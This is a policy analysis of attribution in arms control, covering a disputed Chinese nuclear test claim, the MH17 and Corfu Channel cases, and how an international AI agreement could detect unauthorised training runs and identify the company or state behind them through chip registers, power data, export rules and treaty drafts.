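At the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, also alleged that China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock.

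China called the charge groundless and a pretext for new American tests. Its suspicion about American motives had some basis. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) notes that President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, responded on the day of the accusation. He said the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. Five days later Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, cited Floyd's statement to rebut the charge, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

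Floyd gave a fuller account in a second CTBTO statement on 17 February (CTBTO, 2026). The network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far smaller than a 500-tonne explosion, which is roughly the smallest test the network can currently identify, and Floyd said that nobody could confidently determine their cause from these data alone. His two statements are compatible, but the first was easy to misread as a finding that no test had taken place. Because the network cannot identify very small tests, its failure to identify one is weak evidence that none took place.

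American officials put the event's magnitude at 2.75. Seismologists often estimate the size of an explosion in hard rock with the formula

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ W

where m is the magnitude and W is the yield in thousands of tons of TNT. A magnitude of 2.75 gives about 5 tons, although the formula comes from much larger explosions and is unreliable at this size. The US State Department's estimate is 10 tons, according to SWP's *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from a Berlin research institute that advises the German government. Decoupling in rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. If China used it, the real yield was 200 to 400 tons.

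SWP argues that such a high yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions that states use in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. This argument is partly circular, because the high figure comes from assuming that China muffled the explosion, and China would have had little reason to muffle a lawful one. Without that assumption, the signal fits an explosion of about 10 tons, which chemical explosives could produce.

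SWP also suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing. That would require both signals to have come from the same place, but the coordinates in Floyd's statement are about 59 kilometres apart. Estimated locations for such faint events can be badly wrong, so the distance does not disprove a collapse, though it gives the theory no support.

Other specialists were more cautious. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found strong compression waves relative to shear waves, a pattern that an explosion can produce. Liang reports that NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation, because an earthquake can look similar, especially when only one station has recorded it well. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found no sign of a test in satellite images, but China would have tried to hide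 such signs if it had tested in secret. The United States may have better evidence that it has not published. On the public evidence, a small nuclear test is possible but unproven.

Nobody disputes which country would be responsible. The events took place near China's old test site at Lop Nur, hundreds of kilometres from any border, so a location error of even 100 kilometres would not point to another state. If the CTBTO called them a nuclear test, it would therefore in effect be accusing China, even without naming it. That is a good reason to leave the final judgement to states, but doing so leaves governments without an impartial verdict when the data are ambiguous.

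If the treaty had been in force, an early inspection could have helped. Underground nuclear explosions produce radioactive gases that can seep to the surface, including argon-37, half of which decays every 35 days. By the time DiNanno spoke, more than five years after the event, almost none would have remained. Inspectors could still have asked the Council for permission to drill. One inspection could not have covered both reported locations, because the treaty limits the inspection area to 50 kilometres in any direction.

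The two governments have instead discussed the matter privately. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) cites a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report of quiet talks about China's nuclear arsenal, amid American doubts about China's compliance with the test ban. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Better detection would help determine what happened in future cases like this one, where the location already shows who was responsible.

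### Why air safety investigators do not assign blame

The 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires a state to investigate when a foreign aircraft crashes on its territory and people die. Under Annex 13 of the Convention, the only objective of such an inquiry is to prevent further accidents, and "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability".

The main reason is that pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers are more likely to admit mistakes if investigators are not building a case against them. Annex 13 therefore restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings outside the investigation, although a national authority can release them if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future inquiries. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built can also send representatives to join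 the investigation. This brings in the people who know the aircraft best, including some whose work may have caused the crash.

The rules suit accidents, in which nearly everyone involved wants to prevent a repetition. Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was a harder test. It broke up on 17 July 2014 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting Ukrainian forces, and all 298 people on board were killed. Ukraine handed the safety inquiry to the Netherlands, which had lost 196 citizens, and Russia sent a representative.

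The Dutch Safety Board reported in October 2015 that a Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile system, had brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. Investigators identified the warhead from the damage, the shape of metal fragments and the sound that the cockpit microphones recorded in the final milliseconds. They ruled out a bomb on board and a missile from another aircraft. They calculated that the missile had come from within an area of about 320 square kilometres, and explained that finding the exact launch site was outside their mandate. Both Russia and Ukraine had Buk systems, so identifying the weapon was not enough to show who had fired it.

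The Board's chairman, Tjibbe Joustra, soon told journalists that pro-Russian rebels had controlled the area in question, which his investigators had kept out of their findings. Similarly, readers could infer from the FFM's account of the Douma cylinders that an aircraft was involved. The Board also concluded that Ukraine had had enough reason to close its airspace before the crash. A body that may not assign blame can still criticise a state's conduct if it presents the criticism as a lesson for safety.

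Russia took part in the inquiry but did not accept its results. Its aviation agency disputed the type of missile, and the Russian manufacturer argued that the missile had come from a village held by Ukrainian forces. The inquiry did not assign blame, which had helped to bring Russia in, but Russian officials had as much reason to contest technical findings that pointed towards their side as they would have had to contest blame.

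### The criminal case and the 2025 rulings on MH17

Police and prosecutors from Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine ran a separate criminal investigation. They used intercepted phone calls, witness accounts, and photographs and videos of the missile launcher on the road. In 2016 they concluded that the missile was launched from a field in separatist territory, and in 2018 they traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade based in Kursk.

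In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian separatist, in their absence, of murder and acquitted a third Russian. It found that the three convicted men had helped bring in and deploy the missile system, but it could not establish who had fired it. The investigators said in February 2023 that there were strong indications that President Putin had approved the supply of the system, but that the evidence was not strong enough to prosecute him or anyone else.

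The Netherlands and other states sought to hold Russia responsible through different procedures. On 12 May 2025 the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that maintains Annex 13, found that Russia had breached the Chicago Convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. On 9 July the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible for the deaths. The judges considered Russia answerable for both the separatists and its own soldiers, so they did not need to decide which of them were in the missile crew. Russia rejected both rulings and appealed against the ICAO decision to the International Court of Justice.

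The safety inquiry took 15 months, the criminal verdict more than eight years and the ICAO ruling almost eleven. The early finding gave the public a reliable account of the cause long before any court could name those responsible. But attribution still required several governments with the legal authority, money and persistence to conduct a second investigation. They also had no international criminal court for the case, because Russia vetoed one in the Security Council in July 2015, a year after voting for a resolution that demanded accountability for the attack without naming the attacker.

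The ICAO ruling also shows that one organisation can do both tasks and keep them separate. ICAO's rules bar safety investigators from apportioning blame, while its Council of member states can decide whether a state has broken the Convention. The Council heard the claims of Australia and the Netherlands under a separate disputes procedure, in which the parties submitted written arguments. The OPCW has no such procedure for an accused state and its accusers to argue their cases before a decision on attribution.

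### Albania's responsibility for the Corfu Channel mines

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, within Albania's territorial waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain took the matter to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution stating that the mines could not have been laid without Albania's knowledge. The Council then recommended that both countries go to the International Court of Justice. Albania was not yet a UN member, but it accepted the Court's jurisdiction in a letter.

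Britain suggested that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help. It relied largely on a former Yugoslav naval officer who said he had seen mines being loaded onto ships. In April 1949, the Court ruled that this evidence was not certain enough for so serious a charge. It left open who had laid the mines and asked whether Albania had known about them.

The Court rejected the idea that a state must know about everything that happens on its territory. Albania's control of its territory did not by itself make it responsible or oblige it to prove its innocence. But that control made it hard for Britain to obtain direct proof, so the judges allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

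Albania had been watching the channel closely and had fired towards British warships there in May 1946. Naval experts whom the Court sent to the coast also concluded that Albanian lookouts would have noticed anyone laying the mines. On this evidence, the Court found by 11 votes to five that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned approaching ships. It held that every state has a duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

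This approach removes the need to identify the attacker but requires proof of what the host state knew. It also produces a narrower finding. The Court held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, not for laying the mines, and whoever laid them went unpunished. The approach would also work poorly where the government has lost control. Syria could not have been expected to know what rebels were storing in Douma, although it would have been responsible for its own helicopters.

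The test-ban treaty is stricter than the Corfu Channel rule in that its duty to prevent nuclear explosions does not mention knowledge. An accuser could therefore start from the location of the explosion and ask what the host state had done to stop the test. Under the 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, Britain had to prove what Albania knew before it could hold Albania to any duty.

The Court also limited how a victim may gather evidence. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's permission and recovered mines to use as proof. The judges unanimously found that this violated Albania's sovereignty, though they relied on what the sweep revealed. Later in 1949 they ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000. Albania refused, and the two governments did not agree on a settlement until 1992.

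## What the detection of an unauthorised AI training run would reveal about who ran it

Developers train an AI model by passing large amounts of data through it on specialised chips and repeatedly adjusting the numbers, called weights, that determine its answers. This whole process is called a training run, and engineers measure its size by counting arithmetic operations. A computation limit would prohibit or require a licence for runs above a certain number of operations. The count is only a rough guide to how dangerous the resulting model could be, but inspectors can check it without judging the model.

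No international agreement limits the computation used in AI training runs, though researchers have proposed limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI development, four of which include a numerical limit. The strictest of these four would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), and the two most permissive would ban runs above 10²⁷. A run of 10²⁶ operations would break two of the four limits and need a licence under the other two.

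Unlike the location of a nuclear test, the location of a data centre is weak evidence of who was responsible for a training run there, because a customer in another country can rent the chips over the internet.

### Seven possible answers to "who"

| Possible answer | Part in the training run |
|---|---|
| Host state | The data centre is on its territory |
| Site owner | Owns the land and buildings |
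| Chip owner | Bought the AI chips |
| Cloud operator | Runs the computers and rents them out |
| Paying customer | Holds the account that rents them |
| Developer | Designs the model and runs the training |
| Directing state | Orders or controls the developer's work, if any government does |

One company can fill several of these roles, as Google does when it trains models on its own chips in its own buildings. But at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe built the data centre, Oracle rents out the computers and OpenAI uses them.

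Anyone who assumed that the owner of the chips had trained the model would often accuse the wrong company, because leading developers normally rent their chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, rents chips to Anthropic and Google.

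Whether a state is responsible for a developer's training run is partly a legal question. If a private American or Chinese company carried out a prohibited run, the United States or China would usually be responsible for it only if the government had directed or controlled it. The host state could still be at fault if the agreement required it to prevent such runs on its territory.

### A month of training at 140 megawatts

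Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. The run takes

t = C / (N × r)

where C is the total number of operations, N is the number of chips and r is the speed of each chip. The result is 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site draws about 140 megawatts (MW).

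The power figure depends on the equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kilowatt for each Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, which would give 100 MW for 100,000 chips. The general allowances for servers, networking and cooling in Epoch AI's *Methodology* imply up to 1.7 kilowatts per H100, or 170 MW in total. Any of these loads would be hard to overlook at an ordinary site.

But a site of this size is no longer unusual. Epoch AI estimates that each building at Abilene can draw 147 MW, so one building on a known campus could complete the run in a month. That building would look much the same on a satellite image whether its chips were training a prohibited model or running an existing one for customers.

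The number of chips would not narrow the list of suspects much either. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and the smallest of the five leading developers it studied was using about 615,000. Each could have supplied 100,000 chips from a fraction of its capacity.

The main detection methods differ in what they show and how soon inspectors could use them.

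| Method | What it can show | Readiness | How far it usually reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and power data | A large site and its approximate capacity | In use for large sites | Host state, sometimes site owner |
| Chip registers | Who bought the chips and where they should be | Possible with inspections; secure remote checks unfinished | Chip owner |
| On-chip records | What the chips computed | Limited versions exist, with weak security | Cloud operator, or customer if linked to accounts |
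| Network sensors | Data that chips exchange | Strongest versions need new hardware | Cloud operator, or customer if linked to accounts |
| Re-running declared training | Whether a developer's declaration is accurate | Unsolved technical problems | The developer that made the declaration |
| Inspections | Equipment, records and staff at a site | Possible now, with access | Cloud operator, or customer if contracts are open |
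| Whistleblowers and interviews | What insiders know | Possible now, with uncertain reliability | Developer, possibly directing state |
| National intelligence | Communications, plans and orders | In use, but hard for others to check | Developer, possibly directing state |

### Finding the site and the owner of the chips

Epoch AI's analysts recognise a large AI data centre by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. They count the fans on the cooling units to estimate how much power the site uses, and from that they estimate how many chips it holds. On 3 December 2026 the group estimated its coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a likely range of 30% to 79%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the company SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images and sells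 the results to businesses.

Images of a site seldom identify a company on their own. Epoch AI often learns the owner's name from building permits or company statements, but some governments publish few permits. Even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much of it they use, because rental agreements are often secret.

Smaller data centres are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable for those above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. They rely on one test, in which an image-recognition program found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four below it. They also conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden site with 100,000 chips, although hiding one would be difficult.

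Electricity records could help identify who ran an unauthorised training run. The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would send inspectors to sites with unusually high consumption, and governments could share these records more easily than most intelligence. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. An electricity bill also identifies only whoever pays for the power, who may not be the customer renting the chips.

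A register of AI chips would start at the factory. Inspectors could follow new chips from a few places, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips and only three firms make the high-speed memory they need. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, but its catalogue of large sites accounted for only 15% of the total. The chips' owners were therefore better known than their locations, whereas after a nuclear test the location is better known than who was responsible.

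Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million chips to China without tracing them to a company. If an unauthorised run used these chips, investigators might know the country but not the company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks only ownership, and most leading developers do not own the chips they use, so even a complete register of owners would not identify the users.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says international inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Servers around the world could also locate chips by sending them signals and timing the replies. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. That may not identify the host state. For example,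 only a narrow strait separates Singapore from the large data centres in Johor, Malaysia. The method also depends on a secret key in each chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere.

A single run can also take place in several states. Scher and Thiergart expect that improvements in distributed training, in which chips at different sites work on one model, will let many data centres act as one. They therefore recommend focusing more on tracking chips than on searching for secret buildings.

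### What chips and sensors could record

Investigators need evidence from inside the data centre to learn what the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes chips that start only with approved software and sign a record of the code and data they used. Such a record could link a finished model to particular chips. Investigators would still need the operator's account records to learn who had rented those chips at the time.

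Many chips already have similar security features, but researchers have repeatedly broken them. Intel reported that people found 55 flaws in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. A government trying to hide a run would have far more resources than most of these researchers. Manufacturers cannot repair many hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

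Network sensors avoid some of these problems because inspectors can build them separately from the AI chips. The sensors would record a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and investigators would compare it with the job the customer had declared. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one related device in less than two years, but in 2025 Baker and colleagues listed major engineering problems. The strongest sensors would require companies to redesign hardware next to the chips, and investigators could not use encrypted traffic without the key.

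Investigators can also test a declaration by repeating part of the training. The developer supplies its code, data and saved versions of the model, and a computer that both sides trust re-runs randomly chosen segments. A clear mismatch suggests that the declaration is false. Because this method requires a declaration, the developer is already known, and the method is of little help when nobody has declared the run.

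Operators' records of their chips' working time could reveal undeclared runs. The run in the example uses about 69 million chip-hours, while 100,000 chips provide 876 million in a year. If the records left 8% of that time unexplained, the missing time would be enough for the whole run. Baker and colleagues propose checking the records against power meters and other sensors, but expect the measurements to be imprecise. A gap would also point first to the operator, who might not know which customer had caused it.

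Inspectors could close some of these gaps by comparing technical records with contracts, payments and login histories. Companies would resist broad access because their models and methods are worth billions of dollars. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest secure computers that examine confidential material but release only a little information, such as whether a run complied with the rules. If the computer released nothing else, inspectors could learn that someone at a data centre had broken the rules without learning which customer. The operator would have to match the result to an account.

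### When the host and the user are in different countries

American export rules treat the location of chips separately from the nationality of their user. The United States already required licences to supply advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, but those companies could rent chips in other countries. In the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency responsible for export controls, said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way.

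The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to have a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, wherever it is, that provides significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country on an American list.

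The threshold is low compared with the run in the example. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 H100s would reach the threshold. The rule adds together the chips at linked data centres, which makes it harder for a customer to stay under the threshold by renting at several sites.

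Suppose the example run took place in Malaysia, for a Chinese developer that rented chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. Satellite images would point to Malaysia and the rental contract to Singapore. Neither would show that the developer was Chinese, and Malaysian officials might know nothing about the run. A chip register could also mislead, because the chips' owner might be a foreign company's local subsidiary. Quartz (2026) reported on questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained advanced Nvidia chips without the required licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

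The November rule requires data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts, so operators may also have to find out what a customer is doing with the chips. An American rule of January 2026 on exports to China had already made customer checks a condition of some licences, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* explains that, under that rule, exporters must list intended remote users who are based in China or certain other countries, or whose parent company is.

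Investigators could use these records to trace the chips to the customer and its parent company, which they cannot do with satellites. But the records depend on what customers disclose and how carefully companies check it, and other governments cannot inspect them without American cooperation. A parent company's address in Beijing would not show that the Chinese government ordered the training run.

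### How Anthropic named three Chinese labs

AI companies have already accused named developers of copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had done this with OpenAI's models, but it did not publish the underlying data.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, made a more detailed accusation on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation the next day.

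| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request data, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

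Anthropic said that internet addresses had also helped, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same people and behaviour on their services. The MiniMax campaign was still going on when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the labs allegedly used services that resold it. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic therefore had to look beyond the account holder to name a lab. Investigators of an unauthorised training run could face the same problem if a reseller had rented the chips.

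If Anthropic's description is accurate, the links to particular employees are strong evidence, because an innocent explanation would have to account for many matching details. But Anthropic did not publish the request data, internet addresses or payment records, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions. Anthropic also competes with the three labs, and it argued in the same statement that the campaigns strengthened the case for restricting chip exports. An independent investigator with access to the records could provide more convincing evidence.

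Anthropic also had information that inspectors at a data centre might lack. The alleged copying took place through its own service, so it could examine each account's activity. That activity did not show where the labs trained their models or how many operations they used. A cloud operator has similar records for the customers who rent its chips, and could combine them with evidence of the computing done on those chips.

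Anthropic presented evidence about the labs. It warned that the Chinese Communist Party controls some foreign labs, but presented no evidence that Chinese officials had ordered the three campaigns.

### Evidence that a government gave the order

Evidence of a government's role is more likely to come from people than from machines. Large training projects involve many staff who could reveal a prohibited run. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini listed 1,254. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, with anonymous reporting and financial rewards. Governments could set up such programmes without waiting for new hardware.

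How well these programmes would work is uncertain. A government could use a small, carefully chosen team, and AI systems now do more of the work that once required engineers. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train those systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. An engineer might also know that the company had ordered a run but not whether a minister had asked for it.

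Intelligence services may be able to intercept that request. Baker and colleagues suggest that under an agreement between the United States and China, other countries could rely on each rival to watch the other. That would give both governments a strong reason to look for violations, but neutral countries would have to take much of the evidence on trust, as Britain's allies did after the Salisbury poisoning.

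Another proposal would require cloud operators and host governments to report violations. They should usually notice a prohibited run before international inspectors do, so Baker and colleagues suggest treating a failure to report as a sign of involvement. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it inferred that Albania must have known about the mines in the Corfu Channel. The inference is reasonable if the operator could see what the customer was doing, but much weaker if encryption hid the work or the operator was merely careless. A prompt report does not prove innocence, since an operator could blame a customer to protect itself.

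The final step would be easier if a government trained the model itself, through a ministry or its armed forces, because investigators would not need to find a separate order. Scher and Thiergart expect states to be involved in future major AI projects.

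## Ways to divide detection and naming in an AI agreement

An agreement that limits AI training would have to settle who confirms that a prohibited run took place, who names the company or state behind it, and who imposes a penalty. No such agreement exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, but that their summit produced no major breakthrough.

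### Who makes each decision in the treaty drafts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that warns superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as one example of how governments could prohibit superintelligence. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring and inspections.

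| Decision | Who takes it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and halting a prohibited run | The party that discovers it | None |
| Answering another party's concern | The party under suspicion | 36 hours to acknowledge, five days to explain |
| Inspecting a suspected site | The Executive Council, by consensus | Host must give access within 24 hours |
| Identifying who ran the training | Nobody in particular | None |
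| Finding a violation | The Executive Council | None |
| Calling for sanctions | The Executive Council | None |
| Sabotaging or destroying AI hardware | Any party, as a last resort | None, but the Council reviews each action |

The draft has no separate attribution step. It may not need one to blame a state, because each party promises not to permit prohibited runs by anyone within its jurisdiction. The Council could find the host state in violation without knowing which company trained the model. The draft leaves open whether a state that discovers a run, reports it and halts it has still broken that promise.

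Investigators would not have to establish anyone's purpose either, because the draft treats any unauthorised development over its limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, purpose is decisive.

The Council can act only by consensus, with no exception for an accused member, so China or the United States could block a finding against itself. Either could also veto an inspection in another country. However, a single party may take "Protective Actions", from cyber operations to military strikes, if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is breaking the limits. The draft does not define credible evidence. The party must publish a statement identifying the activities and equipment it is targeting, but need not name the developer. The agreement could therefore permit a government to bomb a data centre even if the Council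 never agreed on who had been using it.

The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an earlier version of the draft, *Article IV*, in which an international agency would decide whether a declared run broke the treaty, then give all parties enough information to judge for themselves. In the later version, the technical body shares such information with the United States and China, and the Council makes the finding.

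Other proposals are less specific about how to divide detection from naming. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, left the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their study of verification and assume that the likely cheats are well-resourced governments, so they have less reason to ask which company was responsible. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that a technical body with staff from certain member countries could verify compliance, and warns that the choice of verifiers affects security and political support. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn policy goals into claims that the two countries can check.

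*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes sending serious or repeated violations to a multilateral body similar to the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear inspections. Participating states could then restrict exports to the violator or cut off its access to shared computing.

Koopmanschap and Barten also set aside the institutions that would settle disputes. Of the eight proposals they compare, seven include on-site inspectors and four include switches that disable chips, but only two require cloud operators to check their customers' identities. MIRI's draft is not one of the two. Its register would record where large groups of chips are, how many there are and how they are connected, but not who rents them.

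### Why stopping a run needs less evidence than naming its author

In the earlier example, a Chinese developer rents 100,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre through a subsidiary in Singapore. The developer tells the operator that it is running an existing model, but starts a 29-day training run of 10²⁶ operations. All three countries belong to the agreement. On day 10, inspectors notice that the chips are exchanging data in a pattern typical of training.

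Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The run passes MIRI's approval threshold in about four minutes and its absolute limit in about seven hours, so nobody could identify the developer in time to prevent a breach. But if the operator cuts the power on day 11, that would still prevent more than 60% of the planned training. Under a looser limit of 10²⁶ operations, the halt would prevent the breach.

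To stop the run, inspectors need to know where it is and who controls the electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can shut down every chip in a facility from a single point. MIRI's draft requires operators to switch off chips if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about how the chips are being used, even if nobody has found a violation. The United States or China could veto the technical body's decision, but Malaysia could still act on its own.

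A halt also justifies acting on weaker evidence, because a mistake costs less. In a simple model, which does not come from any of the drafts, stopping a run is worthwhile if

p > C / (C + H)

where p is the probability that the run is prohibited, C is the cost of stopping a lawful job and H is the harm of letting a prohibited one continue. If that harm is 20 times the cost, a probability of about 5% is enough. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, an unnecessary two-day halt on 100,000 chips would cost about $10 million. A false accusation against a state could lead to sanctions or an air strike, so the cost of a mistake would be far higher and investigators should demand much better evidence.

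Naming someone on day 10 would also be risky because the most visible companies are the data centre's operator and the subsidiary in Singapore. The developer's staff and records are in China, and a public accusation might lead Beijing to refuse access to them, as Assad refused to admit the IIT. The United States could instead raise the case privately through the new incident channel, which would let China stop the developer without first admitting responsibility.

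### Why a halt without a name may not be enough

A developer can save its partly trained model and continue elsewhere. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers takes up roughly 14 terabytes, including the extra data needed to resume training. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy it in about three hours, within the 24 hours that MIRI's draft gives a host to admit inspectors. During that time, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site, but the inspection rules do not cover data leaving by cable. Unless the operator also cuts the network connection, a halt may only delay the training. Governments have to know who the developer is to prevent it from resuming.

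Deterrence also depends on naming the violator. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers two ways to enforce an agreement. Members might hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and stop training by withholding them. In the less favourable case, they would have only sanctions and appeals to the Security Council, and Finke expects that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. An unidentified violator's reputation would not suffer, and a developer that expects to stay anonymous risks only the money it spent on the interrupted training run.

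Separating detection from naming may also be partly artificial where chips are registered and operators keep good records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing, including the user, chip type and hours. An inspector who found a prohibited run in such a log would also see the user's account. A rule against naming that user could stop the inspector from announcing a conclusion, but the inspector would still have the evidence.

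Even so, the account may belong to an intermediary, as in the Malaysian example. The logs may also be wrong. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, and that additional checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, it leaves considerable room for cheating. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, it would be about 100,000 chips, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computing the company was using.

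These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different stages of a response. Inspectors could stop a run within a day and preserve the evidence of who was behind it, then wait for better proof before accusing anyone.

### Five designs compared on the same run

An agreement could divide detection and naming in at least five ways. None of the proposals compares them, so the ratings below are inferences from the chemical, nuclear and aviation cases and the details of the Malaysian example.

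| Design | Speed | Access | Protection of trade secrets | Resistance to false accusation | Chance of a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body reports facts and states name the culprit | Fast halt; accusations at any time | Good | Good only if members receive summaries | Weak | Depends on the accuser's allies |
| One body with two successive teams | Fast halt; naming within months if records survive | Good in Malaysia, uncertain in China | Fairly good | Fairly strong | Moderate |
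| Two separate bodies | Fast halt; slowest naming | Best for the detection body | Weaker, because more people see the data | Strongest | Moderate, if the second body keeps its mandate |
| The host state answers for any run | Fastest | Poor if the host fears blame | Best | Strong on location, weak on fairness | High for Malaysia, low for the developer |
| National investigation with international help | Fast if the host is willing | Full or none, depending on the host | Good | Moderate | High for local companies, low for foreign ones |

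A combination would probably work best. Malaysia would be required to stop the run immediately, and the attribution team of a single international body would start tracing the developer the same day.

### Publishing facts and leaving the accusation to states

An AI agreement could work like the test-ban treaty and leave governments to interpret the data. In the Malaysian case, the organisation would tell all members on day 10 that a large training run appeared to be under way at a particular site. Malaysia could halt the run the next day. Because the organisation would not accuse anyone, it could keep working with both Washington and Beijing.

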